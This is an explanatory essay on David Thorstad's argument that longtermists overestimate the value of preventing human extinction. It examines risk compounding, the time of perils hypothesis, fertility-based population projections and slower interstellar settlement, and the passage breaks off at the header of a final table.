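# David Thorstad on Population Growth and the Value of Preventing Human Extinction

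## The estimates Thorstad criticises and his three objections

Human extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent all later births. Philosophers disagree about how much preventing those births matters. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so extra happy lives add value. Someone who holds that view and expects a very large future population has reason to think extinction far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. Longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, often argue this way. They use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some conclude that reducing this risk even slightly does more good than saving many people from malaria.

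The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the form of this reasoning but disputes the numbers. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that longtermists have inflated the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He objects, first, that they consider risk over the whole future, although people today can influence it only in the near future. Second, he argues that they ignore the dangers that would remain after a successful intervention. Third, he argues that they count how many people a region could hold rather than how many will be born there.

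Thorstad, now an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, wrote the paper at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had published some of the estimates he criticises. It appeared as a working paper in July 2023, and the journal *Ethics* published it in 2024 under the shorter title "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk".

Throughout the paper, Thorstad grants his opponents the total view and judges actions by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Other critics attack these premises by denying that creating happy people is good, giving less weight to people in the distant future, or refusing to let very improbable outcomes guide a choice. Thorstad thinks such objections will struggle to succeed as long as longtermists' estimates stand. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves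 and MacAskill (2021) estimated that NASA's survey of nearby asteroids saved about 500 future lives per $100, using a future population figure they regard as low. They estimated that $100 spent on bed nets against malaria saves 0.025 lives. The survey's figure is 20,000 times higher, a difference that competing considerations could hardly outweigh.

Thorstad's models also treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. He leaves out disasters that would permanently cripple civilisation without killing everyone, partly because many of the estimates he criticises also leave them out and partly to keep the models simple.

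### How longtermists count future lives

The estimates all use the same method. The estimator picks a region and works out its carrying capacity, the largest number of people its resources could support. If a life lasts about a hundred years, that number is also the number of lives per century. The estimator then multiplies it by the number of centuries humanity might live there to get the total number of lives.

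In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people. A billion lives per century for ten million centuries makes 10¹⁶ lives. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill considered ten billion people per century for five hundred million years, which makes 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. He asked readers to picture one stick figure for every ten billion people. About ten figures would represent everyone who has lived so far, and five million would represent the people who could follow.

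Greaves and MacAskill took their figures from Newberry's 2021 technical report, *How many lives does the future hold?* For Earth, Newberry multiplied a United Nations projection of about 11 billion people by a million years, a reasonable lifespan for a mammalian species. The Sun puts out roughly two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so for the solar system he multiplied Earth's population by two billion and got about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century. For the Milky Way, he proposed multiplying the solar-system figure by the number of stars, at least 10¹¹. The product is about 10³⁰, but Newberry printed 10²⁵, apparently by mistake, and Greaves and MacAskill copied the lower number.

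Thorstad sets the five estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |

Thorstad omits Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for digital minds (possible conscious beings that run on computers), which reach 10⁴⁵ lives for the Milky Way. He leaves them out because nobody knows whether such minds are possible, likely or valuable, and because their population might change over time very differently from the human population.

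Each total in the table assumes that humanity settles the region, fills it and lasts that long. Calculating the expected number of lives requires weighting the scenarios by their probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill judge that any reasonable weighting yields at least 10²⁴ lives, and they also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

Bostrom used his total of 10¹⁶ lives to calculate the value of reducing risk. He multiplied it by a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, and got 10⁸, so even that small a reduction would be worth as much as saving a hundred million people. He called the 10¹⁶ estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

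### Cumulative risk

The multiplication is correct. Thorstad's first objection concerns the kind of risk the 10⁻⁸ refers to. Period risk is the chance of extinction within one period, here a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of extinction at some point over many periods. If the period risk is a constant r, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. A risk of one per cent per century therefore becomes a cumulative risk of 63 per cent over a hundred centuries. All 10¹⁶ lives will exist only if humanity survives ten million centuries, so Bostrom must mean a reduction in the cumulative risk over that entire span.

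A reduction of only 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk corresponds to an enormous reduction in period risk, here the risk per century. It leaves humanity with at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all ten million centuries. Setting (1 − r)ᴺ equal to 10⁻⁸, with N = 10 million, gives a period risk r of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 540,000. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, a small error that doesn't affect the argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, which is roughly a hundred thousand times higher than 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

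Thorstad adds that people today have little influence over the risk in most of those centuries. They can lower it in their own century and perhaps in the next few, but mostly not a million centuries from now. Keeping it low for that long would require extraordinary cooperation between generations that cannot monitor or punish one another. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk and the target is an average of one in a million, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to compensate.

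### Background risk and the time of perils

Background risk is the extinction risk from sources an intervention does not affect. Preventing an engineered pandemic preserves the long future only if nothing else destroys humanity soon afterwards.

The effect on the estimates follows from a short sum. Suppose that v people live in each century and that the total risk per century is a constant r. Humanity reaches the end of the first century with probability 1 − r, the end of the second with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of future lives is therefore

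v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

With ten billion lives and a 20 per cent risk per century, this comes to 4 × 10¹⁰ lives, or four centuries' worth. Greaves and MacAskill estimated 10¹⁴ for the same planet and population. Stopping the sum after ten thousand centuries changes almost nothing, because at that level of risk humanity has almost no chance of lasting that long.

Thorstad's worked example is a model by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In their model, a $250 billion programme lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by one per cent. On one of their three estimates of that risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000 if total risk is 20 per cent per century and the programme lowers risk in the present century only. The best global health charities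 save a year of life for about $100.

Thorstad (2022) had made the general point before, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which extended a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. His later article, *High risk, low reward*, sets out the result. Suppose an action lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. If each century is worth v, the expected value of surviving, counting the present century, is v/r. Multiplying the two gives fv, which does not depend on r. A higher r means that the action raises the chance of survival by more, but it lowers the value of surviving in the same proportion. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2 per cent, and eliminating this century's risk is worth one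 extra century of human life. Even an action that lowered the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths of a century if r is 20 per cent.

That result is awkward for longtermists, many of whom use high estimates of risk to argue that their cause is important. Thorstad thinks their best response is the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He models it with a risk of 20 per cent per century for N centuries and a much lower risk afterwards. Without that fall, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent per century, the same action is worth 160v. With a perilous period of ten centuries the value drops to 27v, and with fifty centuries it is back at 0.1v. He compares two people who each face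 a 20 per cent daily chance of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to invest heavily in surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to make her remaining time happy.

Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis is true in the form longtermists need. The astronomer Carl Sagan, and later Ord, hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how greater wisdom would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which rich societies spend more and more on safety. Thorstad calls it one of the best arguments, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. For lack of space, he doesn't address the argument that advanced artificial intelligence might place civilisation under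 a single power able to manage every other risk. Some of his critics rely on that possibility.

### Replies about risk over time

Ord replied to Thorstad in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agrees that surviving for a billion years takes an average risk of about one in a billion per year, but denies that Bostrom's intervention has to lower risk to that level. Bostrom needs only "at least a small chance (say 1 in 1 million)" that risk will fall that far for other reasons. If it does, an action that gets humanity through the present century helps bring about the long future that follows. Ord notes that risk this low does occur in nature, since the nautilus has survived for some 500 million years.

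Ord is right that the intervention need not itself cause the later fall in risk, and a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will become extremely safe is well above Thorstad's threshold of 10⁻⁸. But that chance is too small to restore Bostrom's conclusion. It leaves about 10¹⁰ expected lives out of 10¹⁶, so reducing near-term risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million. Coming within a factor of ten of his figure requires at least a ten per cent chance that humanity will become extremely safe. Ord's best guess is "much higher" than one in a million, but he gives no number.

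Ord argues similarly about background risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would last a million years, but even a one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself add more than a million years to humanity's expected lifespan. He regards permanently high risk as the more contentious assumption. Another commenter asked him why, and suggested that this was the main point of disagreement. Ord also dislikes the word "mistakes", because he thinks Thorstad merely prefers different modelling assumptions. This complaint has some force for the first objection, because Thorstad concedes that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false, only misleading.

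Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations and political theory at the University of Nottingham, objects to the constant r. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), he starts from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years, and Rendall finds only the first figure believable. He argues that a constant rate would be appropriate if we knew that the risk was constant, but we do not. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has also suggested that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

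Uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction greatly changes the estimated chance of long-term survival. Suppose that Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent and a rate of 0.01 per cent are equally likely. Averaging the two rates and compounding the result gives a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand years. The correct procedure is to average the two chances of survival, which gives 18 per cent, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

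Rendall also distinguishes recurring dangers from one-off dangers. An asteroid may strike in any century. Superintelligent artificial intelligence may turn out to be impossible, and if people do build it and survive the transition, the danger may be over. Compounding a one-off danger century after century exaggerates it. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other risks. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten per cent. Five per cent of Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴ lives on Earth is 5 × 10¹², more than a hundred times what the formula yields at a constant 20 per cent. Rendall gives little support for the five per cent figure. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5 or 50 per cent, he said it was his subjective judgement.

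The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, reasons in the same way. Suppose there is a ten per cent chance that near-zero risk is possible and, if so, a ten per cent chance that humanity would reach it after escaping a particular catastrophe. The value of averting that catastrophe then falls by a factor of a hundred, which is a large correction but small compared with the numbers in the table. A commenter replied that the case for longtermism has changed, because it now depends on a future technology that can remove all other risks, an assumption that people who doubt superintelligence will not accept.

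These replies considerably weaken Thorstad's first two objections, because a longtermist need only give the time of perils hypothesis a moderate probability rather than believe it. On Thorstad's own figures, a five per cent credence in two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent raises the value of a ten per cent reduction in risk from 0.1v to about 8v, though how much good that is depends on v.

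### Why population size is a separate question

An estimate of future lives has two factors, the number of people in each century and the expected number of centuries. Risk affects the second. Thorstad recalculated all five estimates with v(1 − r)/r, and the outcome for the larger regions is striking:

| Estimate | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
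| Earth (MacAskill) | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. The solar-system estimate is still 4 × 10¹⁹ lives, about five billion times the number of people now alive, because it assumes 10¹⁹ people in each century. With v that large, lowering this century's risk by one millionth of one per cent of its present level is worth fv, or 10¹¹ lives. That is a thousand times what Bostrom claimed for his reduction, even at a level of risk that was supposed to defeat the longtermist's case.

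The figure also assumes that the solar system is full from the start, which nobody believes. Thorstad spreads each population evenly over time so that he can apply the formula, and he points out that this can only help his opponents. If the solar system filled up after ten thousand years instead, humanity would have about two chances in ten billion of surviving until then at 20 per cent risk per century, and the 4 × 10¹⁹ lives would shrink to about eight billion. Population dynamics describes how a population changes through births, deaths, migration and settlement, including when people settle a region, how fast they multiply there and whether they ever approach its carrying capacity. Newberry assumed that settlement is quick compared with humanity's lifespan, so that average population roughly equals carrying capacity.

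Thorstad's third objection is that longtermists have no good reason to equate the two. Better prospects of survival do not answer this objection. Even if humanity were certain to last a million years on Earth, there would have to be ten billion people in each of those ten thousand centuries to reach 10¹⁴ lives, and many demographers expect the population to peak within this century and then decline.

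## Human numbers on Earth: carrying capacity against demographic projections

For most of history, a region's carrying capacity was a reasonable guide to its population. Thomas Malthus described the mechanism in 1798. When output rose, parents could feed more children, and the population grew until average income had fallen back towards subsistence. In this Malthusian regime, the amount of food a region could produce roughly determined how many people lived there.

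After industrialisation, output grew faster than population, and people had fewer children as they became richer. Thorstad points out that present technology could support far more than eight billion people at a standard well above subsistence, but parents have not chosen to have that many children. The reasons he cites are women's empowerment and paid work, new ideas about family size, and the decline of religion. The global fertility rate, the average number of children per woman, fell from over 5 in 1965 to about 2.3. The replacement rate, which keeps a population constant, is about 2.1.

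Economists still disagree about why fertility is falling. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fitted a model to data from 236 countries since 1950. They found fertility trending down in 219 countries and levelling off in none. The recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, and none of the usual explanations fits that pattern. They conjecture that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Thorstad's argument does not depend on the cause. If parents' choices rather than food limit the population, Earth's carrying capacity is weak evidence of its future population.

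### How many births remain

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition, projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect an earlier and lower peak of about 9 billion around 2056.

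The UN still expects about as many people in 2100 as Greaves and MacAskill assumed for Earth. Thorstad relies on the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears for a projection of what happens afterwards. Their *With a Whimper* (2023), published in 2025 as the chapter *Depopulation and Longtermism*, uses a model that follows each year's newborns as they age, have children and die. It takes the UN's central projection up to 2100 and then lets every country's fertility move over a few decades to 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so four-fifths of all human lives would already have begun. MacAskill's total of 5 × 10¹⁶ is more than a million times larger than the projected number of future births, which would fill only three of his five million stick figures.

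Geruso and Spears do not predict that fertility will settle at exactly 1.66. They ran the same projection for rates between 1.0 and 1.8:

| Long-run fertility rate | Where it was typical in 2023 | Share of all human births still to come | Year in which births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2345 |
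| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 2270 |

A short calculation gives a similar answer. The UN's figures imply about 134 million births a year, or 4 billion in a generation of thirty years. If the fertility rate is f, each generation is f/2.1 times the size of the one before, and the total number of births, in billions, is

4[1 + f/2.1 + (f/2.1)² + …] = 4/(1 − f/2.1).

At a fertility rate of 1.66, each generation is 79 per cent as large as the last, and the generations sum to about 19 billion. At 1.8, they sum to 28 billion. Geruso and Spears get higher totals because they follow the UN's projection until 2100, before fertility reaches its final level. Every row of their table includes the births in that projection, so the shares for 1.0 and 1.5 are close.

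Total births are much more sensitive to the fertility rate near replacement. The formula gives 84 billion births at a rate of 2.0 and 840 billion at 2.09, and at 2.1 the total has no limit. This is why projections for 2300 differ widely. In IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the demographer Samir KC reports a central figure of 4.2 billion people, with fertility converging on 1.75. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion, a sixteenfold gap, compared with a 1.6-fold gap in 2100.

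The sum also assumes that fertility never recovers. If it stayed at 1.66 for ten generations, about 300 years, and then returned to replacement for good, there would be about 13 million births a year. If people live to 80, that would maintain a population of roughly a billion, which is what Bostrom assumed for Earth. Over a million years, it would produce about 1.3 × 10¹³ lives, still about an eighth of Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴. Even a recovery after twenty generations, with about 100 million people left, would produce more than 10¹² lives in that time.

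Geruso and Spears admit there is "something silly about following the projection down forever". Their argument needs only a few centuries of low fertility, because they fear that a few hundred million people could not sustain a complex economy or survive a disaster that a larger population would. Thorstad has to assume more. For the future to hold only 20 to 30 billion lives, either fertility must stay below replacement until almost nobody is left, or the shrunken population must die out for some other reason.

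The effect of the projection also depends on extinction risk. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, Thorstad's formula gave 40 billion expected lives for a constant population of ten billion. A fertility rate of 1.66 lowers that modestly, to about 15 billion. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, the formula gave 10 trillion, and the same fertility rate cuts it to 19 billion, a factor of about five hundred. On Earth, therefore, the population objection has the most force against people who expect humanity to become safe and are not persuaded by Thorstad's arguments about risk.

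### Will fertility stay low?

The best evidence comes from women who have finished having children. Annual fertility rates can mislead because women who postpone births depress the rate temporarily, even if they later have just as many children. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore distinguish annual rates from cohort rates, which count the children that women born in the same year have over their lives. Their earlier chapter lists 27 countries with good records where the cohort rate has fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950, and the rate has not risen above 2 again in any of them.

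Fertility sometimes partly recovers. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that 55 countries and territories had annual fertility rates below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them, the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those have since dropped back below 1.5. Much of the rise occurred because the trend toward later childbearing slowed.

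Geruso and Spears add that no known force would pull the average towards two. Nobody chooses a whole population's average the way a couple can choose to have two children. Geruso and Spears cite the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who put the chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300 at 90 per cent. They also note that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was off by less than 4 per cent. Forecasts a few decades ahead do well because many of the people included, and most of the future parents, are already alive, so that accuracy is little guide to the year 2500.

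Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, makes a related objection in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*. He says the two economists dismiss, in their book *After the Spike*, the possibility that future generations will want different things. Their chapter does allow for a reversal, and the 90 per cent estimate leaves a one-in-ten chance of one. Still, the record of below-replacement fertility covers only a few generations, and the 27 countries went through many of the same social changes at about the same time, so they are not 27 independent tests of what people will want in several hundred years.

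Some critics think selection will raise fertility even if most people's wishes stay the same. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in 2010 that high-fertility groups, many of them religious, would make up a growing share of humanity. In a reply to David Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued more generally that current low fertility is unstable, because selection will probably raise it at some point unless someone actively suppresses the process.

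The argument requires most children of high-fertility groups to stay in them and have large families too. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the population and has 2.5 children per woman, while everyone else has 1.66. If all the group's children stay and have equally large families, it equals the rest of humanity in number after about eleven generations, or 340 years. But 2.5 is only 19 per cent above replacement, so the group shrinks if more than 16 per cent of its children leave and adopt the majority's family size.

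Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) doubt that real groups meet these conditions. They divided India's population into sixteen groups by education, region and religion, and found that fertility was falling in every one. Geruso and Spears, who worked on that study, remark that "high fertility" once meant six children, now means 2.5, and may soon mean 1.8. They also cite Tom Vogl's finding that where overall fertility is below 3, differences between families raise the next generation's rate by only about 4 per cent on average. In simulations by the atmospheric scientist Stephen Warren, a small group with consistently high fertility took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. Thorstad thinks that leaves plenty of time for the group's customs to change.

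These replies work well for the next few centuries but are less convincing over the hundreds of thousands of years that longtermists have in mind. Greenblatt's argument needs only some inherited tendency, cultural or genetic, that makes people want larger families under modern conditions, even if no existing sect keeps its children. Such a tendency could emerge and spread at any time while humanity survives, and a delay of seven centuries is short in a future of a million years. Extinction risk again makes a large difference, since humanity has a 93 per cent chance of surviving seven centuries at a risk of 1 per cent per century, but only a 21 per cent chance at a risk of 20 per cent.

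Technology might also make children easier to have and raise. Optimists expect machines to take over more housework and childcare, and better fertility treatment to help people who want children later in life. Thorstad replies that fertility kept falling despite similar improvements in the past. Washing machines and disposable nappies removed a great deal of work, many countries nearly halved their working hours, and incomes rose.

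This record is strong evidence against the idea that a little more convenience would be enough, but weaker evidence about inventions that would change who has to do the work. Geruso and Spears consider artificial wombs and "synthetic nannies", which could let people or governments create children without anyone giving up years to pregnancy and care. They do not rule these out, but ask why anyone should be confident that they will arrive within the next 300 years, before population decline may leave too few scientists and engineers to invent them.

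In his comments on Thorstad's paper, Ord defends the longtermists' method without predicting that any of this will happen. He concedes that carrying capacity is probably a poor proxy for long-term population in many situations, but thinks it is probably better than extending today's trends for millions of years. He calls it a "simple defensible rough model".

He is right about extending today's trends, as the effect of even a late recovery shows. But population could also settle at a level unrelated to resources, and Thorstad's weaker claim is that rejecting the pessimistic projection does not commit anyone to expecting a population at carrying capacity. For Earth alone, this intermediate case does little damage to the longtermist's argument. A stable population of one billion yields a tenth as many lives as one of ten billion, whereas MacAskill's estimate and the projection differ by a factor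 of a million. Carrying capacity is thus a tolerable guide for Earth if the population stabilises at all, but a very bad one otherwise.

### Extinction compared with smaller losses of population

Fertility also affects how longtermists should spend their money. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99 per cent. The survivors could repopulate the planet, so only extinction would destroy the whole future. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), later a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Alexandrie and Eden ask whether standard population models support the assumption that humanity would recover.

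The argument begins with governments that care only about people alive now. Suppose that an extra dollar spent on a particular danger lowers its probability by c, and that the danger would kill a share u of the present population. Governments that spend sensibly will equalise cu across all dangers at some value λ, because otherwise they could save more lives by moving money. If the danger would also reduce the number of present and future lives by a share w, a longtermist's extra dollar is worth cw, which equals λw/u. Its value therefore varies between dangers with the ratio w/u, the proportion of lives lost in the long run divided by the proportion lost at once. This ratio is 1 for extinction and close to 0 for a disaster from which humanity fully recovers.

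Three models of fertility give different ratios. In the Malthusian model, each survivor of a disaster has more land and other resources, so people have larger families until the population returns to its old level. The ratio is below 1, and preventing extinction takes priority. If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had without the disaster. A disaster that kills half of humanity then leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1 for disasters of any size.

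The third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, assumes that parents value their own consumption and their children. After a disaster that kills people but spares buildings and machines, each survivor has more capital, so wages and wealth rise. Greater wealth makes children easier to afford, but higher wages mean that parents lose more income when they take time off to raise them. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly recovers from losses below 13 per cent, while larger losses grow over time. The ratio is highest, at nearly 2.4, for a disaster that kills about 35 per cent. They warn against concluding much from this calibration, which assumes a constant population before the disaster and no technological progress.

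A disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion gives a firmer result. If a nuclear war killed half the population and wrecked half the factories, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would not change, and in models where fertility depends on wages and wealth, family size would not change either. The loss would be permanent and the ratio would again be 1. This result assumes that halving both people and capital halves output, which leaves out the effect of a smaller population on the rate of invention. It also assumes that natural resources do not limit production.

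Alexandrie and Eden apply the same reasoning to an intervention that adds people. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000. Giving the region one person's average share of the world's capital, so that the added person does not dilute the capital already there, costs another $40,000. At $45,000 per life, $100 adds 0.0022 people to a population of 8 billion. If that proportional increase lasts forever and the future holds 10²⁴ lives, the gain is 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, about a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity.

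This figure combines assumptions that fit together badly. Greaves and MacAskill reached 10²⁴ by supposing that people or digital minds may fill the space available to them. But in a world that full, resources limit the population, so an extra person today would not raise it permanently. If the future instead holds 25 billion lives, the same calculation gives 0.007 lives per $100, less than a third of what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for bed nets alone. Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take their estimate literally and that it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely. They offer it to show that some other intervention could rival preventing extinction.

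They also accept that resource limits might return, either because selection raises fertility or because artificial intelligence lets machine labour multiply until it runs short of energy or land. Preventing smaller disasters would then no longer have a lasting effect on population, though permanently adding resources, or protecting farmland from permanent destruction, could still be as valuable as preventing extinction. Donors can also seldom choose to prevent disasters of only one size, because money spent on preparing for pandemics lowers the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks together.

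If low fertility is the main threat to a large future, raising it is an obvious alternative to preventing extinction. On the total view, a lasting return to replacement fertility could be worth almost as much, since it could turn tens of billions of future lives into trillions. Geruso and Spears want longtermists to treat depopulation as a cause in its own right, whereas Thorstad uses their projection to argue that preventing extinction is less valuable. Geruso and Spears admit that nobody yet knows what to do about depopulation. They know of no policy that has brought a country back to replacement after a long decline, and they think coercive policies have ruined lives without clearly changing fertility. Aris reports that Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate had fallen to a record low of 0.87 in 2025,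 from 1.24 a decade earlier.

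## Settling other stars: what slower expansion does to the estimate

Projections of falling fertility describe people on Earth, but settlers with empty planets to fill might live under something closer to the Malthusian regime, in which more resources meant more people. Thorstad doubts this but accepts it for the sake of argument, and asks how quickly such settlers would spread.

Thorstad starts from a model that is generous to longtermists on this point. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two ways for a foundation to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would add 10,000 healthy years of life, based on cost estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Spending it on work such as pandemic research would very slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The model assumes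 that settlers then leave in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the inhabited region grows as a sphere around Earth.

### Tarsney's model

If one unit of value is 10,000 healthy years of life, the public health option is worth exactly 1. The long-term option is worth

p ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ n(st)] e⁻ʳᵗ dt,

where t is the number of years since settlement began, a thousand years from now.

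| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| vₑ | Value of life on Earth per year | 6 × 10⁵ (6 billion people) |
| vₛ | Value of life around each settled star per year | 3 × 10⁴ (300 million people) |
| s | Speed of settlement, in light-years per year | 0.1 |
| n(st) | Number of stars within st light-years of Earth | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light-year in the galaxy, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond it |
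| r | Annual rate of events that cancel the benefit | Left open |
| T | Time at which the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |

The bracket gives the value of civilisation in year t, and e⁻ʳᵗ is the probability that nothing has cancelled the benefit by then. Extinction would cancel it, and so would the arrival of another intelligent species that would have replaced humanity anyway. Tarsney thinks the rate of such replacements is at most one in a million per year, so at higher values r is almost entirely extinction risk. Thorstad treats it as extinction risk alone.

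To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he multiplies that fraction by one percentage point. He calls the result "almost certainly far too pessimistic", since early spending should achieve more than average spending. The figure of 300 million people per star is admittedly arbitrary. It allows for the many stars without an Earth-like planet.

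With these numbers, the long-term option is better if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.34 per cent per century. Tarsney considers that threshold to be at the high end of plausible long-run risks. If people never settled other stars, the value of each year would stay constant and the threshold would fall to 0.000000012.

Thorstad says that many authors put r above 1.34 per cent per century. But the estimates he cites are for the present century, whereas r describes the period starting a thousand years from now. Risk could be high today and r still low if the time of perils hypothesis is true, and perhaps even if the dangerous period lasts several centuries. Tarsney does not assume that risk will keep falling after that, because new technology may bring dangers nobody has yet imagined.

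### A thousand years between voyages

In Tarsney's model, settlement continues past each star without a pause. Thorstad thinks research on migration supports slower expansion. The first settlers on a planet find plenty of land and have little reason to leave. Many people want to move on only after the population has grown, the planet has become crowded and opportunities have shrunk. He supposes that this takes a thousand years and that the next star is five light-years away. Settlement then advances at 0.005 of the speed of light, one-twentieth of the speed Tarsney assumed. Thorstad leaves everything else unchanged and finds that the break-even risk falls to 0.0000145 per year, about 0.145 per cent per century.

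A twentyfold reduction in speed lowers the threshold by a factor of only about nine and a half. While settlers remain inside the galaxy, the number of stars they have reached grows with the volume of the sphere, as (st)³. Integrating t³e⁻ʳᵗ over a long period gives 6/r⁴. If d is the density of stars, the settlement part of the value is therefore approximately

8π p vₛ d s³/r⁴.

Dividing s by 20 divides the value by 20³, or 8,000. To restore the original value, r⁴ must also fall by a factor of 8,000, so r must fall by a factor of about 9.5. Lower risk has such a strong effect because a civilisation that lasts longer also has more time to reach new stars.

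The working paper contains two slips. Thorstad writes that, at the old break-even risk of 0.000135, slower settlement makes the public health option five hundred times better than the long-term one, but his own formula gives about 4,700 times. The ratio is below 8,000 because life on Earth adds some value at any speed of settlement. A footnote also swaps the two star densities. Thorstad cannot have used the swapped values in his calculation, because they would give a threshold of about 0.0000015. Tarsney's densities give 0.0000143, which is close to the figure Thorstad reports.

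The next table applies both speeds to the same formula. A value above 1 means that the long-term option beats public health.

| Annual risk | Risk per century | Value at 0.1 of light speed | Value at 0.005 of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
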